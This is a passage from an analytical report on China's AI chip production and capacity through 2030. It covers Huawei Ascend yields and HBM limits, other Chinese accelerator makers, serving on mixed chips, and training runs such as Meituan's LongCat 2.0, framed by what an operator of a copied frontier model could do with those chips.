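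Huawei can sell a die that has a defect as a chip with fewer working cores, a practice called binning. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks limits on yield or capacity explain why the Ascend 910B has fewer cores than the original 910. Binning makes yield reports hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* discusses a Korean report that four out of five 910Bs were defective. The Korean wording could mean that those chips were unusable or that they had some defect. The second reading fits the table, where 18% of dies as large as the 910C's have no defects.

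Published yields for SMIC's newer processes come from rumors and unnamed sources, and they vary widely. In 2025, Nenni reposted a Korean press article in *Huawei, the leader in Chinese semiconductor development*. The article expected a yield of about 30% for 5 nm, at prices 50% above TSMC's. Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent claims tipster* reports a tipster's much higher figure, but also quotes another leaker who says it was made up. According to an analysis reposted in the forum discussion *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, N+3 needs a yield of at least 50% for the Ascend 950 to succeed in mass production.

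Huawei would probably have enough logic dies in 2026 even if yields were poor. Its 1.07 million 950s need 2.14 million dies, or about 2.7 million if a fifth are lost in packaging. At 50 good dies per wafer, that takes about 4,400 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better will be 60,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so the 950s would use about 7% of it. If the yield were half as high, they would use 15%. SMIC uses the rest of the capacity for phone processors and other companies' chips, but it could move some of it to Ascends if Huawei had enough memory for them.

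China is also adding other sources of logic dies. Hua Hong, its second-largest contract chipmaker, has begun 7 nm-class production and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. With similar yields, that would be enough for roughly as many 950s as Huawei is making in 2026. Huawei is building its own factories too.

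### Forecasts through 2030

Forecasts of Huawei's output have differed mainly over memory:

| Forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, using only Chinese HBM from 2026 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | not given |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 800,000 | 1.5 million | not given |

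*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, includes a high case that is deliberately more generous than public estimates. Even in that case, Huawei's computing output falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's production to fall in 2026 as foreign HBM ran out. With enough HBM, they thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs that year. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for serving leading models at scale, but Huawei then used it in the 950PR, which accounts for half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

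CXMT's expansion matters more after 2026. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% over that period as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. These assumptions give about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028.

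CXMT could beat these figures, as it beat its own schedule for HBM3E. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's total DRAM capacity to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. The newer SemiAnalysis figures imply about 500,000 by 2028. But even with twice as much HBM as Epoch AI expects for 2028, Huawei would reach only about 2% of Nvidia's output by arithmetic speed, or 6% by bandwidth.

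Smuggled HBM could let China make more chips, though probably not enough to catch up. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028. Huawei would then make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calls this case implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per GB.

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. One published estimate puts China's total DRAM capacity in 2030 at 1.4 million wafers a month. In Epoch AI's scenario, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, about 14 to 20 times its output from all sources in 2026 but still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei doubles the speed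 of each new generation and gives its 2030 chip 384 GB of memory, though Huawei hasn't published that chip's specifications. If Huawei used less memory per chip, the same HBM would support more chips, and SMIC's capacity could become the limit.

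## Chinese inference chips from Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others

Huawei makes about half of the accelerators that Chinese companies ship. The market research firm IDC tracks ten other Chinese suppliers, led by Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, the independent designer Cambricon and Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin. Their chips could also run a copied model, so counting only Huawei's output would understate the chips available to a Chinese operator.

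### Shipments through mid-2026

Cunningham gives an estimate of 142,000 Cambricon accelerators shipped in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* first published the number before the year ended, as a forecast of Cambricon's output. IDC's full-year count was lower, at about 116,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

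Cambricon's shipments then sped up. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that IDC gave Cambricon 5% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's 678,000 chips made up 34%, which implies a total of about 2 million chips, with about 100,000 from Cambricon. 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026) puts Cambricon, Kunlunxin, Hygon and Moore Threads at between 50,000 and 100,000 chips each.

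| Company | Design | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | specialized | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | specialized | 265,000 | 133,000 |
| Cambricon | specialized | 116,000 | 90,000–100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | specialized | 116,000 | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | GPU | about 83,000 | about 60,000 |
| MetaX | GPU | about 66,000 | not given |
| Iluvatar CoreX | GPU | about 50,000 | not given |
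| Moore Threads | GPU | not given | 50,000–100,000 |

The approximate figures are calculated from IDC's market shares. The published shares don't include two smaller GPU companies, Biren and Enflame, though Cunningham notes that Biren has disclosed more than 10,000 deployed chips. T-Head shipped at the same rate as in 2025, while Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon grew. In May, Morgan Stanley forecast that Cambricon would take 14% of the domestic market in 2026 and Alibaba about 5%, but by IDC's count Alibaba was still ahead of Cambricon at midyear.

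Unit counts are a poor guide to computing capacity because they count small cards and flagship chips alike. Cambricon aimed to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including at most 300,000 of its leading Siyuan 590 and 690 models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Forecasters also disagree about what to count. DigiTimes expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than half of them Huawei's. A TrendForce forecast of 5 million for China may include foreign chips.

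### GPUs and specialized chips

Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar make general-purpose GPUs. A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that can run almost any program with enough parallel work. Moore Threads, whose founder used to run Nvidia's China business, has a programming toolkit called MUSA, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA. Because the hardware resembles Nvidia's, programmers can keep much of the structure of their existing code.

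A specialized chip gives up some of that freedom. It devotes more of its silicon to the operations that AI models use most, above all matrix multiplication, and less to the circuits that let a GPU handle irregular code. The chip is faster and uses less power on work that suits it, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*, which puts Huawei, Cambricon and T-Head in this group. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that IDC counted 1.016 million non-GPU accelerators in the first half of 2026, slightly more than half the market.

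The savings can disappear when a new model contains an operation that the chip's designers didn't expect. Suppose the operation takes a tenth of each step on a GPU. If a specialized chip has to run it on slower general-purpose cores, where it takes 20 times as long, the whole step takes almost three times as long. The vendor then has to write a kernel that uses the hardware better, if one is possible. On a GPU, a programmer can usually get the operation running sooner, but making it fast still takes work.

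Preparation seems to matter more than the type of chip. AMD's GPUs could barely run DeepSeek V4 on its first day, while Huawei's specialized chips ran it well because Huawei had worked on it beforehand. Cambricon also prepared for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in 2025 and had support ready on release day, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025).

Announcements of such "day-zero" support give little information about speed. In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters and a new architecture that it calls a causal encoder-decoder. 金融界's *摩尔线程称已完成DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash适配，MTT S5000实现Day-0支持* (2026) reports that Moore Threads announced day-zero support for the model on its MTT S5000. The company's engineers had loaded the weights through SGLang, started the service and checked that it answered text questions. The company said the chip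 could also run the model's image tasks, but gave no throughput figures. AMD's chips could have passed a similar test on the day they were barely usable for running V4.

Portable programming tools reduce the work. DeepSeek wrote kernels for V3.2 in TileLang, which can compile the same code for several makes of chip, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence maintains FlagGems, a library with a similar aim. But the holder of a stolen model with an unpublished architecture would have to write the missing kernels without the original developer's help, and at least retune them for each make of chip.

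### Cambricon

Cambricon used to have its chips made abroad. TSMC made the Siyuan 290, which has 32 GB of memory, on a 7 nm process. TrendForce reports that its successor, the 590, entered volume production in the third quarter of 2024 and is probably made on SMIC's N+2 process, which is older than the one Huawei uses for the Ascend 950. The 690 also uses N+2. Only about 20% of Cambricon's largest dies met their specifications, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Similarly, Epoch AI's assumptions imply that 18% of dies the size of the Ascend 910C's would have no defects.

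ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounted for more than half of Cambricon's orders in late 2025. ByteDance is also designing its own accelerators, but these don't appear in IDC's published shares. Orders of that size suggest that Cambricon's Siyuan chips are heavily used in practice. Still, Cambricon has published nothing like Huawei's account of serving R1, and the public evidence doesn't show which large models its chips run in production or how many users each chip can serve.

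The only performance figure in circulation comes from Morgan Stanley. According to The Next Web, the bank's data show the Ascend 950 and the Siyuan 690 producing 50% to 150% more tokens a second than Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The range covers two companies' chips and is given without the model, input length or number of users. In Huawei's tests with R1, changing only the number of users per chip changed throughput by more than a factor of three. The bank's figure is therefore weak evidence of how fast a Siyuan would run a particular frontier model.

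Cambricon doesn't disclose how many chips it ships. On October 26, its chairman, Chen Tianshi, declined to give figures for the 690 and said the company had never told investors it would ship a million chips in 2027, according to *明年芯片出货超100万颗？* (可, 2026).

Cambricon's chip shipments can be roughly estimated from its revenue. The company took in 5.99 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026). Dividing that by 90,000 to 100,000 chips gives an average price of 60,000 to 67,000 yuan, or about $9,000 to $10,000. At the same price, third-quarter revenue of 3.53 billion yuan would mean another 53,000 to 59,000 chips, for a total of about 150,000 by the end of September. Cambricon's revenue target of 13.5 billion yuan for the year would mean 200,000 to 225,000 chips, about twice what it shipped in 2025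 but less than half of the 500,000 it reportedly hoped for. If the 690 costs more than older chips, the true number is lower.

The company has also set a revenue target of at least 100 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028, according to *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026). Even if it meets this year's goal, it would have to sell roughly 700,000 chips a year in 2027 and 2028 at current prices to reach that target.

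### Alibaba's T-Head

T-Head has stronger evidence that its chips can serve very large models. *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Wu, 2026) reports that supernodes built from T-Head's Zhenwu M890 are in large-scale commercial use and run Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Both models have more than 2 trillion parameters. Developers can use the supernodes through Alibaba's cloud, and T-Head says more than 650 companies have used Zhenwu chips.

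Outside developers have adapted their models too. *国产大模型与自主算力基座加速适配* (经济参考报, 2026) reports that MiniMax had M4 running on both M890 supernodes and the Ascend 950DT when it announced the model in December. MiniMax's throughput figures are for the 950DT, and neither company has given one for the M890. The same article reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu served all the traffic for a test version of GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips, but it doesn't name the chipmakers. Although these claims come from companies with a commercial interest in them, the M890 can evidently run models of frontier size for paying customers. It is not known how many chips it needs for a given throughput.

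T-Head announced its next chip, the V900, in September and claims it has three times the M890's performance. The V900 has 216 GB of memory, 50% more than the largest 950DT. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits each, so seven V900s could hold the weights, compared with ten 950DTs. The V900 supports both FP8 and FP4. Its links to other chips carry 1.2 TB a second, compared with 2 TB for the 950DT. T-Head says more than 1,000 V900s can work as one system. The announced specifications don't include memory bandwidth, which is needed to estimate how fast the chip will decode.

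The V900 won't add to supply in 2026, because T-Head plans to start mass production and sales in the first quarter of 2027 (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*). TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026) reports that in August, Alibaba's chief executive expected T-Head's second-generation chip to enter production in the second half of 2026. If he meant the V900, the schedule has slipped.

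T-Head published its software's source code in July, around the time Alibaba began offering Zhenwu supernodes as a cloud service, according to *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026). Outside programmers can now write or repair kernels without waiting for T-Head, which would help anyone running an unusual model.

### Sharing work among different chips

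An operator with several makes of chip can install a complete copy of the model on each make and use a router to send each request to one copy. Only text has to pass between the router and the chips, so the copies can use different software, networks and number formats.

The router has to keep each conversation on the same make of chip whenever it can, because one make generally can't use a KV cache that another has stored. The layout and number format differ. In DeepSeek's published agent traffic, less than 3% of the average request's input was new. A different make of chip would have to process the whole input, about 36 times as many tokens as the new part alone.

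Training one model on mixed chips is much harder. All the chips must combine their proposed changes to the weights after every step, but each vendor's communication software is written for its own chips and links. Data passing between different makes usually takes a slower route through ordinary network equipment. The faster chips also have to wait for the slower ones, so if half the chips in a cluster are twice as fast as the rest and every chip gets an equal share of the work, the cluster runs no faster than if all of them were slow. Engineers can give the slower chips less work, but they must rebalance it whenever the model or the software changes. Chips with different number formats also round the same calculation differently, and these small discrepancies can build up over many thousands of steps.

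Cunningham finds little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several vendors' chips. Hugging Face reports a possible exception, Ant Group's Ling model, which was trained on clusters of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips. It is unclear whether the different chips were used together in the same training steps. A developer can avoid most of the difficulty of mixing chips by training on one make, saving the weights and continuing on another. Baidu used a single make to continue pre-training its Qianfan-VL model, running it on more than 5,000 of Kunlunxin's P800 chips.

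Cunningham lists several Chinese platforms that manage mixed fleets of chips: SenseTime's SenseCore, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink, and Phancy's HAMi vGPU and ModelHub X. These platforms assign separate jobs to different hardware and reduce the engineering needed to move a model from one chip to another. One make of chip might handle a chat service while another runs evaluations or fine-tuning, which leaves large groups of identical Ascends free for training.

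Even with these platforms, adding a vendor takes engineering work. Analysts cited in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) say customers who switch have to adapt their models, individual operations and scheduling systems. DeepSeek has some of China's best engineers, but it has released its serving program only for Nvidia and Huawei chips. The holder of a copied model would probably use chips from only one or two vendors, most likely Huawei and T-Head.

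### How much they add to Huawei's capacity

The other Chinese companies together sold about 838,000 chips in 2025, slightly more than Huawei's 812,000. But they compete with Huawei for the same supplies, so having more chip designers doesn't mean China can make more chips.

Logic dies are the smaller problem. If each of Cambricon's 300,000 planned flagship chips used one die as large as the 910C's, SMIC would get about 16 good dies from each wafer at a 20% yield. Cambricon would then need roughly 1,600 wafers a month, or about 3% of SMIC's expected advanced capacity at the end of 2026. Even two dies per chip would take only about 5%. Patel and colleagues expect that capacity to grow by a third in 2027, to 80,000 wafers a month.

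HBM is scarcer, and any that CXMT sells to Cambricon or another Chinese chip designer is unavailable to Huawei. If these other designers get all the CXMT memory that Epoch AI doesn't assign to Huawei, they will have about 29 GB for every 100 GB that Huawei gets in 2026, and about 47 GB in 2028. If their chips used memory as well as Huawei's, they would add to Huawei's capacity from Chinese HBM in the same proportions.

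Stockpiles are a partial exception. By the end of September, Cambricon had 11.67 billion yuan of inventory, more than twice as much as nine months earlier. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) interprets its rising inventory and bills as a sign that it is reserving suppliers' capacity on a large scale. Chen told investors that Cambricon had written down its inventory by about 500 million yuan, mainly because stockpiled raw materials were aging. Any foreign memory in the inventory would add to what CXMT can supply, but only until it runs out.

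Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to ship 4.8 million AI chips in 2027, as supplies of advanced logic and Chinese HBM improve. Most of the smaller designers' growth, like Huawei's, depends on those supplies improving.

Even so, the existing fleets are large compared with what one model needs. In the first half of 2026, T-Head alone shipped eight times as many chips as DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 Ascends. Most of those chips are presumably already in use, so an operator who wanted to run a copied model on them would have to displace other services or wait for new deliveries.

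## Training on Chinese chips: DeepSeek's failed attempt and Meituan's LongCat 2.0

In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips and failed. Ten months later Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, announced that it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese accelerators. Chinese chips can now evidently complete a very large training run, but it takes about twice as many Ascends to match one Nvidia chip in training as in serving. The models known to have been trained this way still rank below the best American ones.

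### DeepSeek's failed run in 2025

*Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025) first reported DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged it to use Ascends instead of Nvidia's chips. Three people familiar with the matter said DeepSeek then ran into persistent technical problems while training R2. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and continued working with Huawei to run R2 on Ascends. One source said these problems were the main reason R2 missed its planned launch in May.

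Olcott and Wu don't say what went wrong, which Ascend DeepSeek used, how many it had or how far the run got. They cite industry insiders who complain of unstable chips, slow links between chips and inferior software, but those complaints are about Chinese chips in general. Number formats may also have contributed. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, according to Cunningham, and the Ascends available in early 2025 didn't support it, so DeepSeek's engineers would have had to change a training method they had tuned for Nvidia's hardware.

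Other reports, including Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) and The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, repeated the story but added little to the *Financial Times* account. DeepSeek and Huawei did not comment.

Seven weeks earlier, The Information had instead blamed the delay on a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips and said DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with R2's performance, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025). Olcott and Wu also mention Liang's dissatisfaction, along with slow data labeling. These accounts could all be true, since a company short of Nvidia chips has a good reason to try Ascends. The failure is plausible, but it is weak evidence of the hardware's limits, because nobody has explained publicly whether the chips,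 the network or the software caused it. Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newspaper that Huawei was having "growing pains" and would probably adapt.

For V4, the question is how much of the training DeepSeek did on Huawei chips. Cunningham notes that Reuters reported some use of Ascends in V4's training, while Huawei didn't specify the stage. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* reports that DeepSeek gave early access to Chinese chipmakers but not to Nvidia or AMD. Early access helps chipmakers prepare to run a model, but doesn't show which chips the developer used to train it. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Ascends could have done much of the post-training, but finds no proof that Ascends did the pre-training. He thinks DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important runs, though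 it reportedly plans to train V5 on Ascends (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

### How much computing LongCat 2.0 took

Meituan announced LongCat 2.0 on June 30, 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses between 33 and 56 billion parameters for each token, or about 48 billion on average, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of 6 operations per active parameter per token gives

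6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

This figure is rough because it leaves out some work, such as attention over long texts. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would have needed 33 times as much.

Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days on 50,000 chips, assuming that 30% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed went into the model's own calculations. Huawei had reported this utilization figure for Pangu Ultra, an earlier model that it trained on about 6,000 Ascends. Cunningham also assumes that the cluster made progress for between 40% and 75% of the elapsed time and lost the rest to failures, restarts and communication delays.

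Each of the two dies in an Ascend 910C is rated at 376 trillion 16-bit operations a second, half the chip's total. At 30% utilization, a die does 113 trillion useful operations a second. If the cluster makes progress 63% of the time, the average falls to 71 trillion, and 50,000 such dies finish the run in 33 days. Cunningham's range for productive time gives 28 to 52 days. At 12% utilization instead of 30%, the run would take more than 80 days.

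Meituan's own account is consistent with the estimate. Its technical blog puts the training time at more than a month, according to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026). An early version of Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives only "millions of accelerator-hours", while 50,000 chips running for a month would use about 36 million.

### Which chips Meituan used

Meituan hasn't named the chipmaker, but it said each accelerator had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham infers that the chip isn't the 910C, which has 128 GB, and suggests it's the older 910B, which has 64 GB.

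But Huawei's customers often count each die in a 910C as a separate device. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives the 910C's memory as 64 GB and describes eight servers with 128 devices. That is 16 per server, which matches the 16 dies in a CloudMatrix server's eight 910Cs. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, by xyzlabs, reports that outside observers inferred that Meituan used the 910C partly from the 64 GB of memory on each die. Others pointed to Meituan's acknowledgment of Huawei's communication library. Meituan also grouped its chips into supernodes of up to 48 machines, the number of servers in a CloudMatrix 384. The 910C therefore seems at least as likely as the 910B.

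The way Meituan counted its chips affects how efficient the run looks. If its 50,000 accelerators were dies, it used about 25,000 complete 910Cs, which have two dies each. If they were complete 910Cs, the cluster had twice the arithmetic speed, and a run of more than a month would have used only about a tenth of that on average, including lost time.

### How the run went and how good the model is

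Meituan split the training work across its chips in six ways at once, for example by giving different chips different experts, layers or slices of the data. It says the supernodes raised throughput by about 30%. Memory was the main bottleneck, so the software discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later.

Meituan also says that the run needed no rollbacks to an earlier saved state and had no unrecoverable jumps in the model's error. Its software checked for accidentally flipped bits and routed traffic around faulty links. Meituan reports cutting the failure rate by more than 70%, but without the original rate, it is hard to tell how reliable the cluster was.

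If each chip failed once every five years, a cluster of 50,000 would have a failure about every 53 minutes. If each failure stopped the run for 15 minutes, the cluster would lose more than a quarter of its time. Meituan hasn't disclosed how often its chips failed, how much time it lost or what utilization it achieved. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives 98.48% availability on tens of thousands of accelerators for Meituan's previous large model, much better than Cunningham assumes. If LongCat 2.0's cluster did as well, 50,000 dies at 30% utilization would have finished in three weeks. The run took more than a month, so in that case utilization would have been closer to 20%.

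Meituan has released LongCat 2.0's weights, so outsiders can test the model, but they can't tell from the weights which chips it was trained on. The claim that it was trained entirely on Chinese chips therefore depends on Meituan's word. Cunningham considers this technically feasible and consistent with the other details.

On Meituan's own tests, LongCat 2.0 looks close to the American frontier of mid-2026. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored higher, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Tabbit reports that LongCat 2.0 also trailed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests of web research, science questions and instruction following. Third-party benchmarks put it around Google's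 Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, well below the leading models. This gap doesn't show that the chips limited its quality, because data and research skill also matter, and Meituan's AI team has existed only since 2023.

### Xing4.1 and other training runs

China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, has published a more detailed account of a smaller run. Its Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that the hardware was 8,192 Ascend 910C cards and describes the training system. The engineers changed the model and the software to suit the chips, which are strong at matrix arithmetic but weaker at the other calculations their vector cores handle. These changes raised training throughput by 15% to 30%, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026),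 an article in the state-run *Global Times*. China Telecom also livestreamed the status of its training cluster for three days in November.

Xing4.1 did well for its size. In the November rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, it tied for third in agent tasks and came third in coding, ten points ahead of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026).

More developers are following. Chi and Xu report that ByteDance has pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. According to a headline carried by 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, wrote in June that Chinese developers were experimenting with moving earlier stages of training onto domestic chips. DeepSeek's failure in 2025 is therefore no longer evidence that large-scale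 pre-training on Ascends is impossible.

### Post-training DeepSeek V4-Pro on Ascends

Post-training matters more than pre-training to the holder of a copied model, because somebody else has already done the pre-training. In June 2026 a team including Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). This was full-parameter training, which can change any of the model's 1.6 trillion weights, whereas methods that need less compute change only a small set of added weights.

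Some kinds of post-training suit Ascends because they consist mostly of inference. Modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers, according to Cunningham, and separate copies of the model can do that without exchanging data. The chips have to coordinate only when they update the weights. Generating synthetic examples and evaluating models are also inference.

The Shenzhen team took on a harder task, continuing V4-Pro's pre-training on specialized text and then fine-tuning it on worked examples. Both steps require a backward pass and an update across the whole cluster for every batch, so the project is a reasonable test of Ascends as training chips, though a much shorter one than pre-training from scratch. A follow-up paper, *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), extends the work to reinforcement learning.

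The purpose was to make the model better at operations research, the mathematics of problems like scheduling and planning delivery routes. V4-Pro's average score on four benchmarks rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. The team had developed its method on the smaller V4-Flash, whose score rose from 60.5% to 71.8% after it learned from about 10,000 examples. Using 50,000 examples didn't help, because many of the extra ones were poor.

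Making the training efficient took a lot of engineering. With the published open-source recipe, utilization was only 11.67%. The team raised it to 34.22% by changing how it divided the model among the chips and by rewriting kernels. One problem was V4's unusual attention mechanism. The kernel for its backward pass took 17% of the computing time, but the chip's arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that. Another problem was the large number of small operations. A single training step launched more than 200,000 kernels, many of which spent most of their time moving data. The team merged chains of these into single kernels, which made the affected parts of the model about two to nine times as fast. It also built an AI agent to tune the hardest kernels, with gains of 9% to 24% for attention.

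Anyone who wanted to retrain a stolen model would have to do similar work, probably without a published recipe to start from. But even the baseline utilization of 12% would be enough for a modest job, because low utilization mainly makes training slower, and retraining a copied model takes perhaps billions of tokens instead of trillions.

There is less evidence on reliability. In the team's published stability test, V4-Flash trained for 800 steps on 128 devices without a skipped step or a numerical error. That run covered at most 840 million tokens, while LongCat's covered about 40,000 times as many.

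### Why the gap with Nvidia is wider in training

Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does as much training as eight to ten Ascend 910Cs or 950DTs, compared with three to five for inference. The estimate comes from a model of the Nvidia and Ascend systems, since nobody has published results for the same large training run on both.

The GB300's rated arithmetic speed is about five times the 950DT's, which accounts for about half of the training gap. The GB300 has a smaller lead in memory bandwidth, which narrows the gap in decode but not in training. For the training gap to reach eight to ten times, Ascends must also deliver a smaller share of their rated speed, about 50% to 60% of the share that the GB300 delivers.

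Some of that speed is lost to communication between chips. In the Shenzhen project, communication took up 52% of the total running time of the chips' kernels before optimization. Nearly half of the communication time went to combining partial results from chips that had split up a layer or a batch of data. More than a third went to passing data between groups of chips that held successive layers, much of it spent waiting for a slower group. Sending tokens to their experts took only about 15%, because the supernode's network is fast.

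Limited memory makes the dies spend more time synchronizing. Each die has only 64 GB, so the team at first had to split each layer among four dies, which constantly exchanged results. It later split each attention layer between two dies instead. It also moved some of the data each die needs for training, such as the statistics that guide weight updates, into the servers' ordinary memory and fetched it in pieces while the chips were calculating.

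An Ascend cluster also needs many more chips than an Nvidia cluster of equal speed, so it has more parts that can fail and delay the whole training run.

Software affects inference too, but training needs more of it because every operation requires a second kernel for the backward pass. New attention designs often have no efficient backward kernel for Ascends. The software part of the gap can narrow. The Shenzhen team's 34% is already above the 30% that Cunningham assumes, although the team used far fewer chips than a frontier pre-training run would.

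### What a Kimi K3-scale program would take

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a better example of a recent frontier-class model than LongCat. It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it trained the model on, but assuming 35 trillion tokens, as for LongCat, Cunningham estimates that pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The table gives his estimates of how long that would take, along with the time a run of 10²⁶ operations would take at the same speeds. The US government used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold in its 2023 executive order on AI, and the figure has since become a common shorthand for frontier training.

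| Chips | K3-scale run | Run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000 Ascend 950DTs | 90 days | about 375 days |
| 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 49 days | about 204 days |
| 81,000 Ascend 950DTs | 30 days | about 125 days |
| 50,000 Nvidia GB300s | about 5 days | about 21 days |

The estimates are uncertain. For 50,000 Ascends, the K3-scale run could take anywhere from 33 to 146 days, depending on utilization and failures.

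The final run may also account for a fifth or less of the computing that a new model requires. Developers use the rest to test designs and data, train smaller experimental models and do post-training. If the whole program takes five times as much computing as the final run, 50,000 Ascends would need about eight months and 100,000 would need about four. Cunningham therefore estimates that a mostly domestic K3-scale program would take 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year.

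China can make that many. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so one program would tie up between a sixth and a third of them. Those chips would be unavailable for serving models, and several Chinese companies would want to run such programs at once. These companies are already short of computing power. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, according to Chi and Xu.

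The program would be small by American standards. At eight to ten Ascends per GB300, it would need the equivalent of only 5,000 to 12,500 GB300s, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026. A developer with 100,000 GB300s could do about 9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or 36 times the estimated compute used to pre-train K3. The same work would take 100,000 Ascend 950DTs almost two and a half years. American developers rarely publish their training compute, so the exact gap is unknown. K3 shows that an efficient design can produce a strong model with far less than 10²⁶ operations, but American developers can use the same design methods with many times more computing power.

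## Training on Nvidia and serving on domestic chips

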